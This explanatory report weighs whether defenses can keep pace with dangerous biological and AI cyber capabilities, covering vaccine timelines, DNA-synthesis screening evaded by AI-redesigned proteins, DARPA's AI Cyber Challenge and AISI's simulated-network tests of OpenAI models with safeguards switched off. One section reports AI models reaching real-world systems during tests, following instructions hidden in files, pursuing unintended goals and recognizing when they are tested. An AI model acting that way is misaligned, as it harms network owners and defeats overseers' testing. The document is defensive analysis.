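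Some governments authorized vaccines sooner, without evidence from large trials. China authorized a Sinopharm vaccine for emergency use on day 193, and Russia authorized its Sputnik V vaccine on day 213, each because the vaccine seemed safe and produced an immune response. Across the ten vaccines in CEPI's study, authorization by the World Health Organization (WHO) or a regulator with strict standards took 326 to 706 days.

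By the time Britain authorized the first Covid-19 vaccine, countries had reported more than 65 million cases and 1.6 million deaths. Developers also had a head start, because researchers had spent years studying two related coronaviruses. A vaccine against a less familiar pathogen could easily have taken longer.

### How many deaths the vaccines prevented

Watson and colleagues used a model to estimate what 2021 would have been like without vaccines. They used deaths in each of 185 countries and territories to estimate how easily the virus was spreading, apart from the effects of immunity. They then reran the model with the same conditions for spread but no vaccines. They left out China because its large population would have dominated the result and health officials had first detected the epidemic there.

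Many countries record only some of their COVID-19 deaths, so the model's main estimate uses excess deaths, or deaths above the number expected in a normal year. On this measure, 31.4 million people would have died between December 2020 and December 2021 without vaccines, and vaccination prevented 19.8 million of those deaths. The estimate based on official death counts is lower, at 14.4 million deaths prevented.

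The main estimate implies a coverage of 0.63 during the first year of vaccine use. But residual harm also includes people who died before the vaccines arrived. The model's estimate of excess deaths from the start of the pandemic to December 8, 2021 is about 18 million, and roughly 6.4 million of those came before the first dose. If these earlier deaths are included, vaccines prevented only 52% of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred by that date.

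Protection also depended heavily on where people lived. By the same calculation, vaccines prevented about 76% of deaths in high-income countries and 14% in low-income ones. High-income countries had fully vaccinated 69% of their people by the end of the period, while low-income countries had fully vaccinated fewer than 4%. A government that uses a global average to judge whether a release is acceptable could badly overestimate how protected the most vulnerable people are.

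The model probably overstates how many deaths the vaccines prevented. Without vaccines, many governments would have kept restrictions for longer and many people would have been more careful, but Watson and colleagues assume no such changes. In that case, part of the vaccines' benefit was that people could go back to work and school sooner, which a count of deaths doesn't include.

### A vaccine in 100 days

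CEPI wants a vaccine to be ready for initial authorization and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of a pandemic pathogen being recognized. Speeding up the methods used in 2020 would not be enough, because CEPI thinks developers would still need 250 to 300 days if they had to complete the largest trials first.

The 100-day plan has three stages. Developers would spend about five weeks adapting an existing prototype vaccine to the new pathogen and about eight weeks testing it in a rapidly growing group of volunteers. Regulators would then take about a week to approve it for the people at highest risk. They would know that the vaccine produced an immune response, but not yet how well it prevented disease. Researchers would collect that evidence during the rollout, and regulators could widen access as it came in. CEPI accepts that this creates new safety risks and says governments should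 assess them before a pandemic.

The plan depends on five things that would have to exist before the outbreak:

- prototype vaccines for representative viruses from the families most likely to cause a pandemic;
- a worldwide network of trial sites with procedures agreed in advance;
- early signs in the body that show whether a vaccine is likely to protect people;
- factories that can quickly make and check the first experimental batches;
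- surveillance that can identify a new pathogen and show how it is spreading.

Developing vaccines before an outbreak can save a lot of time. When Rwanda declared an outbreak of Marburg virus in 2024, researchers began a vaccine trial within 10 days because they already had a candidate vaccine. Bennett and Embry (2025), in *Preparing for the 100 days mission*, argue for taking libraries of vaccines through early human trials in advance. They also want regulators to approve a vaccine production method once, so that each new vaccine made with it needs less review.

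Defenders cannot make a vaccine for a pathogen that nobody has seen, so they would use a pause to build factories, trial networks and prototypes. That is likely to take years, and the 100 days would still start only when someone recognized the outbreak. A prototype is also of little use if the new pathogen doesn't resemble anything in the library. New natural pathogens tend to be variations on known families, but someone who alters pathogens deliberately might produce one that isn't.

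In *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024) estimate that starting vaccination on April 20, 2020 would have prevented another 8.33 million deaths by the end of 2021, or 57% of the excess deaths in the period. That date is 100 days after the virus's sequence was published and 232 days before vaccination actually began. The estimate assumes that each country's restrictions would have stayed as they were. More than half of the prevented deaths would have been in lower-middle-income countries, many of which the Delta variant hit before they had vaccinated widely.

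If governments had used the earlier vaccines to lift restrictions sooner, the vaccines would have prevented 5.76 million additional deaths, and the average country would have had about 70 fewer days of restrictions. With unlimited manufacturing, stronger health systems and unchanged restrictions, the vaccines would have prevented 11.01 million additional deaths.

Combining the 8.33 million with Watson and colleagues' estimate gives a rough idea of the coverage a 100-day vaccine would have had. Together, the actual vaccines and the earlier start would have prevented 74% to 82% of the deaths expected without any vaccine, depending on which study's count of excess deaths one uses. This is close to the 80% at which release became better than a ban in the two-period example, though that example's harm and benefit were invented.

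The estimate moves each country's rollout forward by 232 days, which optimistically assumes that factories could have produced as many doses in the spring of 2020 as they did in the winter. CEPI paid for the study, although Barnsley and colleagues say they had full freedom in designing it. They warn that earlier vaccination might have changed how the virus evolved.

### How far a pathogen can spread in the meantime

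Suppose that infections double every 10 days. After t days, their number has grown by a factor of

2^(t/10)

After 100 days, the factor is 2^10, or about a thousand. After 326 days, it would be about 6.5 billion, so one infection would become nearly as many infections as there are people. A real epidemic growing this fast would slow down as fewer people remained to infect, and would run out of them before the vaccine arrived.

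An outbreak is also likely to have infected more than one person by the time anyone sequences the pathogen, so the table starts with 1,000 infections on that day.

| Infections double every | Infections by day 100 | Infections by day 326 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | About 1 billion | Population exhausted |
| 10 days | About 1 million | Population exhausted |
| 20 days | 32,000 | 81 million |
| 30 days | 10,000 | 1.9 million |

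With a 10-day doubling time, infections in this calculation reach 8 billion on day 229. Cutting vaccine development from 326 days to 250 would therefore save almost nobody. A 100-day vaccine would save a great many people, but vaccinating them would take time after authorization. If it took another 60 days to vaccinate enough people to slow the spread, a million infections would grow to about 66 million.

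The earlier examples assumed that each month of delay did the same damage. In an epidemic that doubles every 10 days, about as many people are infected in the last 10 days before protection arrives as in all the days before them. Recognizing the outbreak 30 days sooner would cut the number of infections at each later stage of the response to an eighth.

Slowing the spread has an even larger effect. Suppose each infected person infects two others within 10 days. Measures that prevent a quarter of those infections reduce the average to 1.5, so 1,000 infections grow to 58,000 by day 100 instead of a million. If the measures prevent half, the epidemic stops growing. COVID-19 vaccines arrived in time to save millions of people because restrictions and ordinary caution had already slowed the virus, though this did great harm to schools and businesses. Less harmful ways of slowing a pathogen would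 therefore make a fast vaccine much more useful.

### A drug and a budget that fell short

Drugs have an advantage over vaccines developed after an outbreak because governments can stockpile them in advance and doctors can use them to treat people who are already ill. But stockpiling a drug is not evidence that it will work.

The US Food and Drug Administration approved the antiviral drug tecovirimat for smallpox in 2018. Because smallpox no longer infects anyone, regulators judged the drug's effectiveness from animal studies and its safety from tests in healthy volunteers. Researchers later tested it on patients during outbreaks of mpox, a related disease. In a trial of 597 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, lesions did not heal significantly faster with tecovirimat than with a placebo. A second trial, in several countries, stopped enrolling patients in late 2024 after an interim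 analysis also found no benefit.

These results don't settle whether tecovirimat would help against smallpox, but they show how uncertain a coverage estimate is when it depends on animal studies. In the two-period example, a government that wrongly assumed coverage of 0.5 would accept about twice the lapse probability it should.

In the Congolese trial, only 1.7% of participants died, whether they received the drug or the placebo, compared with at least 3.6% of people with mpox in the country as a whole. All the participants received hospital care, which may have saved more lives than the drug could, but they may also have differed from other patients in ways that affected their chances of survival.

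Preparedness can also weaken for political reasons. In August 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine development projects worth nearly $500 million. These vaccines give cells temporary instructions for making a harmless part of a pathogen, and developers can adapt them quickly by changing the instructions. Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech used this method in 2020 for their COVID-19 vaccines. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that mRNA vaccines did not protect well against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu, and the department said it would fund other types instead.

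The vaccines greatly reduced severe illness and death, which matters most in an emergency, though they protect poorly against mild infection after some months, especially when the virus has changed. Other vaccine types may also be useful, but dropping the projects reduces the chance of having a fast option ready. A later government can restore the money more quickly than it can rebuild the teams. Someone who supports releasing a biological capability because good vaccines are coming should therefore allow for the chance that the funding will lapse, just as someone who supports a pause should allow for the chance that the pause will end early.

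### Where attackers have the advantage

Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND describe broad asymmetries between attackers and defenders in *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025). Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) summarizes the five they found, four of which favor the attacker.

| Asymmetry | Side it favors | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Attacker | Pathogens multiply by themselves, while vaccines need testing, manufacture and delivery |
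| Cost | Attacker | Causing an outbreak can cost far less than protecting a population |
| Range of threats | Attacker | An attacker needs one pathogen, while defenders must prepare for many |
| Tolerance for failure | Attacker | An attacker can try again, while one failure of defense could be catastrophic |
| Access to tools and knowledge | Defender | Governments and companies have more money and can work openly |

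The RAND team concludes that biology currently favors the attacker. The defender's one advantage may also shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper and AI makes expertise easier to obtain. COVID-19 showed how much defense can cost. Barnsley and colleagues cite figures that the world spent about $99 billion on vaccination in 2021, and that another €35 billion went to research, development and advance purchases.

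Four of the listed asymmetries favor the attacker and one favors the defender, but this count doesn't measure the attacker's lead because the asymmetries may differ in importance. The point about failure is also too strong if it means that defenders lose everything as soon as a pathogen gets out. COVID-19 vaccines arrived after the virus had spread around the world and still prevented about half of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred by the end of 2021. The list also leaves open whether defenders can keep up as both sides spend more.

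Perhaps the most serious problem for vaccines and drugs is that defenders have to develop a different product for almost every pathogen. Mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, might evade much of the immune system that vaccines rely on. Protection that works against pathogens nobody has identified is therefore especially valuable.

### Protection against an unknown pathogen

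In *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, another RAND study, Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) look for physical measures that could protect civilians from the most challenging biological threats. Physical barriers don't have to be designed for a particular pathogen. A filter that stops small airborne particles will stop a new virus as well as a known one, so governments can buy and install filters before an outbreak. Filters give little protection against pathogens that spread in other ways, such as through food or insects.

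*Respirators* are masks that seal against the face and filter the air. The American N95 standard requires a filter to stop at least 95% of the test particles, and reusable models with rubber seals can last for months. Laboratory evidence for the filters is very good, but protection in daily life depends on how well the respirator fits and how consistently people wear it. Someone who wears a perfectly fitting N95 for half of the time they are exposed reduces their total exposure by less than 48%.

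Trials of masks show much smaller effects than laboratory tests do. A trial led by Mark Loeb compared N95s with ordinary medical masks among about 1,000 health workers caring for patients with COVID-19. About 9% of the N95 group and 10% of the medical mask group caught the virus. The difference was too uncertain to show which mask was better, and some participants may have caught the virus outside work.

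In a larger trial in Bangladesh, researchers gave out free cloth or surgical masks and encouraged people in hundreds of villages to wear them. Mask-wearing rose from 13% to 42%, and confirmed infections with symptoms fell by about 9%. The effect was modest, but more than half the villagers still weren't wearing masks properly, and the masks were not respirators. People might wear better masks more consistently if the disease were much deadlier. A stockpile of respirators could be particularly useful for workers who run hospitals, power plants and food supplies, because their employers can fit the respirators and train staff to use them.

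*Air cleaning* requires less effort from individuals. Building managers can bring in more outdoor air or pass indoor air through fine filters. At Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge, researchers tested portable air cleaners on a COVID-19 ward. They found the virus in the air on all five sampling days before using the machines, on none of the five days with them running, and on four of the five days after switching them off. The study was small and measured virus in the air, not infections among staff or patients. It is good evidence that the machines remove a pathogen from a room's air, but weaker evidence that they would slow an epidemic, since people also infect one another at close range and in places without air cleaners.

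*Far-ultraviolet light* has a shorter wavelength than the light from traditional germicidal lamps. It damages microbes in the air but barely penetrates human skin or eyes, so lamps could shine in occupied rooms. In a room-sized test chamber, researchers in Britain found that it reduced live airborne bacteria by 98%, as much as 184 extra air changes per hour would have. A well-ventilated office might have six air changes per hour. The lamps can produce ozone, which is harmful to breathe, so the rooms still need ventilation.

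Evidence from everyday use is much less impressive. A trial published in 2025 tested traditional germicidal lamps in four Australian care homes, and its main analysis found no clear reduction in respiratory infections. The lamps were only in some shared areas, and residents could infect one another elsewhere. Far-ultraviolet light could do better if it covered more of a building, but testing this would require trials in schools, offices and homes for the elderly. Installing enough lamps to affect an epidemic would probably take years, so it should be done during a pause rather than after an outbreak.

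*Early-warning sequencing* allows an earlier response to an outbreak. Most tests look for a particular pathogen, but laboratories can instead sequence all the genetic material in a sample and search for anything unfamiliar or growing quickly. Zhang's team identified the COVID-19 virus this way from one patient's lung fluid. Regular sequencing of wastewater or of swabs from travelers could in principle detect an outbreak before doctors noticed an unusual group of patients.

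The evidence for early detection is strongest for pathogens that researchers already know how to recognize. A US program that tested arriving air travelers found one variant of the COVID-19 virus 43 days before anyone else reported it in North America. If infections doubled every 10 days, responding 43 days earlier would mean about 95% fewer infections at the start of the response. Finding a new pathogen in sewage is harder, because its genetic material would be a tiny fraction of the sample, and analysts would have to decide that an unfamiliar sequence was dangerous before many people fell ill. Any time officials spend debating how to respond also reduces the benefit of an early warning.

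These measures could work together, since even partial reductions in spread leave more time for vaccines. If respirators prevented 20% of infections and air cleaning prevented 20% of the remainder, together they would prevent 36%. In the earlier example, that would reduce the average number of people each person infects from 2 to 1.28, and the initial 1,000 infections would grow to about 12,000 by day 100. The combined effect is uncertain, however, because both 20% figures are assumptions and no trial has tested such a combination across a whole society.

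### A patch for DNA screening

Another defense, screening orders for synthetic DNA, works before a pathogen exists. Many laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialized companies, which can check whether an order matches part of a known pathogen or toxin. Someone who has downloaded an AI tool for biological design may still need a supplier to turn a design into physical material, so screening limits what people can do with a capability after its release.

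Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested this defense in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They used AI to redesign proteins of concern on a computer, changing the sequences while trying to preserve what the proteins do. Screening programs that look for similar sequences missed thousands of the redesigned versions. According to *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary on coauthor Eric Horvitz's website, the team worked with four DNA synthesis companies to test the screening methods and develop patches.

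The team treated the problem like a software flaw and published only after the companies had updated their systems. The update was much easier to install than most software updates, because a few screening providers can protect a large number of orders.

Even after the patch, the programs missed, on average, about 3% of the redesigned proteins that seemed most likely to keep their original function. The team did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed designs would have worked. The 3% therefore should not be read as the chance that an attack would succeed. It also applies only to companies that screen, and someone with bad intentions could look for a supplier that doesn't.

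The rules permit such suppliers. *ADAPT*, a proposal for a program to detect AI-enabled threats, traces the screening rules to a voluntary industry standard from 2009. The industry group behind that standard has updated it twice, and the United States and Britain have issued their own guidance. Governments have been reluctant to regulate further on their own because doing so could put their companies at a disadvantage. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* offers a partial solution, a free automated system that checks orders without revealing customers' designs. It could also run on the benchtop machines that laboratories use to make their own DNA.

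The developers of screening expect it to keep the most dangerous pathogens out of most people's reach for many years, but they also expect AI protein design to weaken it gradually. AI may produce a protein that does the same job as a dangerous one but has too different a sequence for a comparison to detect the connection. *Beyond sequence similarity* therefore argues for programs that predict what a sequence does. That may be feasible because only a small share of possible proteins work at all, and physical and chemical constraints limit the forms those can take. The proposal begins with toxins, the easiest case, and leaves more complex functions for later research.

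Forecasts of how long the existing methods will last deserve some caution. In April 2025 the US National Academies said that current AI tools could not design a self-replicating organism such as a virus. By September, according to *ADAPT*, researchers had published the first working virus genomes generated entirely by AI. The viruses infect bacteria, not people, and were similar enough to natural ones for existing screening to detect them, but developers had still passed the academies' limit within about five months.

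Governments could also restrict the biological data that AI developers use for training. A researcher quoted in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) suggests tiered access, so that legitimate scientists could still use the datasets with the greatest potential for misuse. Restrictions might slow the development of new design tools, but they might also slow some medical research, and they would do little about tools that people have already downloaded. Screening by every DNA supplier would be more useful against those tools. A government that pauses the release of a new design tool could keep the pause in place until all suppliers within its reach screen their orders and the screening programs have passed a test against designs from the new tool.

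## Using AI to defend against AI-enabled attacks

Patches and vaccines arrive late mainly because people have to design, test and deliver them. AI can do some of that work, so defenders with newer AI, or more of it, may be able to cancel out what attackers do with older or scarcer AI.

A newer model may find flaws that an older one misses, and more AI lets defenders check more code and watch more computers. Either advantage can disappear. Open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, and an attacker who gets around a closed model's safeguards isn't behind at all. Defenders as a group may have far more computing power than attackers, but the small hospital that an attacker picks may have very little.

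In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it was uncertain whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. Officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) have since become more pessimistic. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technology officers, warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Chismon cited the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' problems are political. A defender's AI agent that shuts down the wrong server could stop a hospital from treating patients, so many people have a say in what the agent may do, whereas an attacker needs nobody's permission.

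### Four ways AI could help

In *automatic repair*, an AI system searches a program for a flaw, proves that the flaw is real by triggering it, and rewrites the faulty code. It then runs the program again to check that the flaw is gone and everything else still works. This can save developers a lot of work, but owners still have to install the patch. Suppose developers take two weeks to write a patch and owners take 43 days to install it, the median time Verizon found for fully patching a flaw. If AI cut the writing time to an hour, the total would fall from 57 days to about 43.

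*Constant monitoring* means looking through records of logins, file transfers and other events for signs of an intruder. If a company records a million events a day and its software wrongly flags one in a thousand, checking the 1,000 false alarms at ten minutes each would take about 21 people working full-time. AI agents could check all of them, day and night, and the number of agents a company can run may matter more for this job than whether they use the newest AI.

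AI can also help people design countermeasures faster. How much this helps depends on how much of the total time design takes. The COVID-19 vaccines took far longer to test and review than to design. Faster design is more useful for software defenses, which can reach users quickly. For example, the classifier that Anthropic trained after the Amazon bypass took less than three weeks to reach users.

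Finally, AI could rewrite old code in languages that prevent most mistakes in handling memory. Google mostly left Android's old code as it was. Rewriting such code would remove even flaws that nobody has reported, including some that attackers have found and kept secret. But the new version needs thorough testing, and a safer language doesn't stop attackers from using stolen passwords. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, accept that such advanced techniques may work for some well-equipped companies but think they are far from the reality at most.

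### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested automatic repair in a two-year competition called the AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025, and their systems had to work without human help. Trail of Bits (2025), the company that came second, explains that teams scored points for finding flaws, proving they existed and patching them correctly, with rewards for speed and accuracy.

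For the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the organizers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software, and the competing AI systems searched 54 million lines of code. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), taking 45 minutes per patch on average. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% and patched 25%. Some accounts give lower percentages for the final because DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number.

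The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and produced patches for 11 of them. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that all 11 patched flaws were in Java programs. The systems patched none of the six real flaws in C, an older language in which memory mistakes are common. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams kept searching after the final and had found 83 flaws in critically important software by March 2026.

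DARPA gives an average cost of $152 per successful task, counting every team's successes separately. Total spending was $359,000, or about $6,600 for each distinct flaw that at least one team patched. The seven teams often repeated one another's work, so a single defender would pay less but would probably miss more flaws.

These results allow a rough estimate of coverage. Suppose attackers would have done equal harm with each of the 63 planted flaws. If defenders patch 68% of the flaws and 9% of machines never get the patches, as in the Qualys data, long-run coverage is about 0.62. In the two-period example, a government with that coverage should prefer a pause to a ban if the probability that the pause lapses is no more than 50%, but it should not release the capability. Better AI would raise the share of flaws that defenders patch but would not by itself get the patches installed, so even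 a perfect repair system would reach coverage of only 0.91.

The competition had no attackers, so it could not test whether defenders would have finished before them. Organizers also chose which flaws to plant, and these may have been easier to find or fix than those in an ordinary program.

### Fixes and reports in Linux

Linux developers are using AI in their everyday work, with some signs of success. On November 8, 2026, Linus Torvalds announced a test version of Linux 7.4 and wrote that "various AI fixes" accounted for much of its unusual size. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) reports that he also passed on good news from Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains BPF, a part of the kernel that runs small programs in a restricted environment. Starovoitov had said that BPF fixes were now arriving faster than new bug reports.

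A backlog shrinks only when a team fixes reports faster than new ones arrive. A team that has 300 reports waiting, receives 100 more each month and fixes 120 will catch up in 15 months, but if it fixes only 95 a month, the backlog will keep growing.

The evidence is still thin. Torvalds did not say which fixes AI had written, so his announcement doesn't show whether AI-written fixes alone outnumbered the reports. In the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026), Torvalds said that Starovoitov's claim "sounds lovely if true" and that most other parts of the kernel probably hadn't reached that point.

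People also have to review the changes. Lorenzo Stoakes, a kernel developer at the chip designer Arm, announced the same week that he would stop reviewing most code outside the areas he maintains, because AI had produced more than he could handle. He told The Register that AI-generated work now made up half of what he saw in review. If other reviewers do the same, fewer fixes may reach users even if AI writes more of them.

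### The UK institute's December test

On December 1, 2026, AISI published a result that is much worse news for defenders. It had tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network. The security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and the NCSC reviewed its design. Unlike in its earlier simulations, AISI did not plant a weak route for the models to find.

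| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Claude Mythos Preview had only in April become the first model to complete an easier AISI simulation with a planted route, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for much longer.

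AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that its results do not show what the public can do with the models, because AISI switched off their cyber safeguards for the tests. OpenAI also tightened the safeguards before it launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. But safeguards offer little protection once an open-weight model has similar capabilities. If open models remain four to seven months behind, attackers could have a comparable model between March and June 2027.

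Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that automated protection software was running during AISI's test, but no person or AI responded to incidents. The test is therefore strong evidence that careful design and automated protection may not be enough against an AI attacker, but it provides very little evidence about whether defenders with equally good AI could stop the attack. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections for technical reasons, and the systems lacked the latest patches.

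An active defender would have had some time to respond. Suppose a monitoring team has a 10% chance each hour of noticing the intruder and shutting it out. An attack that takes 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would succeed only about 1% of the time. One that takes 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median, would succeed about 20% of the time. At that success rate and $168 an attempt, an attacker who could keep trying would spend about $850 per success on average. The 10% is invented, and defenders might learn from every failed attempt, but the example shows how faster attacks can make the same monitoring less effective.

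A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They still had no login details, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI regards the runs as starting from "assumed compromise", as though an intruder had already gained a foothold. The perfect success rate therefore applies to the stages after that point. If a model had a 30% chance of gaining the foothold from outside, it would succeed in 30% of its attacks overall. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately. The error should only slightly reassure defenders, because real attackers often gain their foothold through a stolen password or a careless employee.

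The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. Thesis9 notes that this gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to navigate, so the effect on the result is unclear. AISI considers the result a minimum for the models' abilities, since more money, better tools or a human guide could improve their performance.

### Building defenses first

If attackers and defenders will both get powerful AI, it matters who can use it well first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea *differential technological development* in *Existential Risks* (2002). He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. For example, he wanted defenses against nanotechnology weapons to be ready before many independent powers could build the weapons.

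Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They distinguish three kinds of technology that can reduce the risk from another technology. Safety technologies change the dangerous technology itself, as safeguards do for an AI model. Defensive technologies reduce the harm it can do, as software patches do. Substitutes provide similar benefits with less danger, as low-carbon energy does for fossil fuels. Governments can fund any of these early while delaying the technology that creates the risk.

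Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a related proposal in *My techno-optimism* (2023). His *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, would speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, in areas such as cybersecurity and protection against disease. He is wary of letting a small group decide who can be trusted with powerful technology, so he prefers defenses that anyone can use. By that standard, a program like Glasswing is only a partial success, because one company chose who could use the model.

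Speeding up a defense can do as much good as a pause. In the earlier example, where the defense takes a year and the buffer is six months, finishing the defense six months sooner prevents as much harm as a six-month pause. It also avoids delaying the capability's benefits and the risk that a pause ends early. A government can do both, and Buterin himself has come to see a use for pauses. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested that governments should be able to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare.

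Both proposals require someone to predict which technologies will favor defense, and this is hard when attackers and defenders can use the same system to find flaws.

### When defensive tools help attackers

Attackers are already using defenders' tools. On November 24, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Many attackers were combining cheap open models with software that security professionals had created to test defenses.

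The NCSC found that AI had made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper, though it said that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability. Organizations that had followed ordinary security advice would have been much safer, but so many have not followed it that these attacks can do a lot of damage.

The rise was also slow to become visible. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that earlier in November, officials were still saying experts had not seen exploitation increase in line with the number of discovered flaws. The two statements may concern different measures of attacks. Still, a government that had waited for clear evidence of AI-assisted attacks before acting would have lost about two months of a buffer of only four to seven months.

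Developers could try to share tools that repair flaws and withhold tools that build attacks. These tools overlap, because an automatic repair system has to trigger a flaw to prove it exists. DARPA nevertheless got all seven finalists to agree to publish their systems as open source, so that anyone maintaining important software could use them. OpenAI instead offers a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer cyber restrictions to approved security users and monitors how they use it. Requiring approval keeps out many attackers, but it may also exclude volunteers and small companies that need the model's help.

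### Organizations that adopt late

Even excellent defenses can't protect an organization that doesn't use them. Murphy and Stone call organizations *trailing-edge* if they depend on old software, have too few security staff and struggle to install patches quickly. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19% had given any staff cybersecurity training in the previous year.

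Murphy and Stone argue that this neglect was partly rational. Skilled attackers were scarce and focused on targets that would pay well, so a badly protected company could reasonably expect to be left alone. AI removes some of that protection by making each attack cheaper. Suppose an attack costs $10,000 in skilled labor and has a 10% chance of success. It is worthwhile only if the victim would pay more than $100,000. If the same attack costs $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra in the AISI test, it is worthwhile against a victim who would pay $1,700.

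Attackers can also move from well-defended targets to weak ones. Suppose coverage is 0.8 for organizations with good defenses and 0.1 for late adopters. If 30% of the potential harm would fall on late adopters, average coverage is 0.59. If attackers shift their efforts so that late adopters face 70% of the potential harm, average coverage falls to 0.31, although nobody's defenses have become worse. An estimate of coverage based on the best-defended organizations could therefore be far too high.

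Large technology companies can protect some late adopters by updating their products automatically or hosting their systems. Murphy and Stone agree that this helps, but many companies also run their own software that no outside provider maintains. Murphy and Stone expect late adopters to spend more on defense mostly after attacks have done substantial damage. A government that wants to end a pause sooner could pay for upgrades at hospitals, water companies and other essential services before such damage occurs. The NCSC has also called for urgent investment, and its *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed.

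### Whether defenders can trust the AI

An AI system that guards a network may need access to nearly everything on it. If it makes a serious mistake, pursues a goal its owner didn't intend or follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a file, it could do more damage than an ordinary intruder. The concern is practical, since models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests over the summer of 2026, as Martin reported in September. Testing a model before giving it such access may not reveal the problem, because models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, according to Bengio and colleagues.

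Defenders can reduce the danger of relying on AI by giving it work that people can check. A patch written by AI has to pass tests and review before anyone installs it, so its users don't have to trust the system that wrote it. Monitoring is harder to check because the response may have to be fast. If a monitoring system can only alert a person, a five-hour attack at night may be over before anyone sees the alert. If the system can disconnect computers without approval, it can respond in seconds, but a false alarm could shut down a hospital. A sensible compromise might let it disconnect an ordinary laptop immediately but require a person's approval for anything that patients or customers depend on.

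People have had the least time to test the newest models. If defenders spend three months checking a model before they trust it with their networks, a lead of four to seven months over attackers with open models shrinks to one to four months.

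## Testing whether defense can keep pace with attack

An estimate of coverage can go out of date after a release, because attackers may spend more once they have the capability and defenders may spend more in response. Defenses that remove 80% of the harm today may remove a larger or smaller share when both sides have ten times as much AI. Researchers first studied the offense-defense balance to explain wars over territory, but their methods also help to estimate that future share for software and disease.

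### When more effort on both sides helps attackers

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) explains why the ratio between defensive spending and the attack spending it cancels can change with the amount spent. If $1 million of defense cancels $3 million of attack, $2 million may cancel more or less than $6 million. A wall along half of a border does little good, because invaders can go around it. A wall along the whole border may keep nearly all of them out, so doubling the spending can much more than double the protection. France did not extend the Maginot Line, its chain of fortifications, along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940.

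Software works in a similar way. Suppose a program has N flaws, attackers find A of them, and defenders find and fix D. If each side's discoveries are random and independent, the number of flaws left for attackers to use is

A × (N − D) / N

The table applies this to a program with 1,000 flaws when both sides find the same number.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws attackers can still use |
|---|---|
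| 100 | 90 |
| 300 | 210 |
| 500 | 250 |
| 700 | 210 |
| 900 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 0 |

Better tools help attackers at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once defenders have found more than half of the flaws, further improvement leaves attackers with fewer and fewer that defenders have missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern *offensive-then-defensive scaling*. An AI system that raises the number of flaws each side finds from 100 to 500 almost triples the danger, while one that raises it from 100 to 900 leaves the danger unchanged. Curl, in which Claude Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw after earlier AI searches, may be close to the bottom of the table. Many less thoroughly searched programs are probably still near the top.

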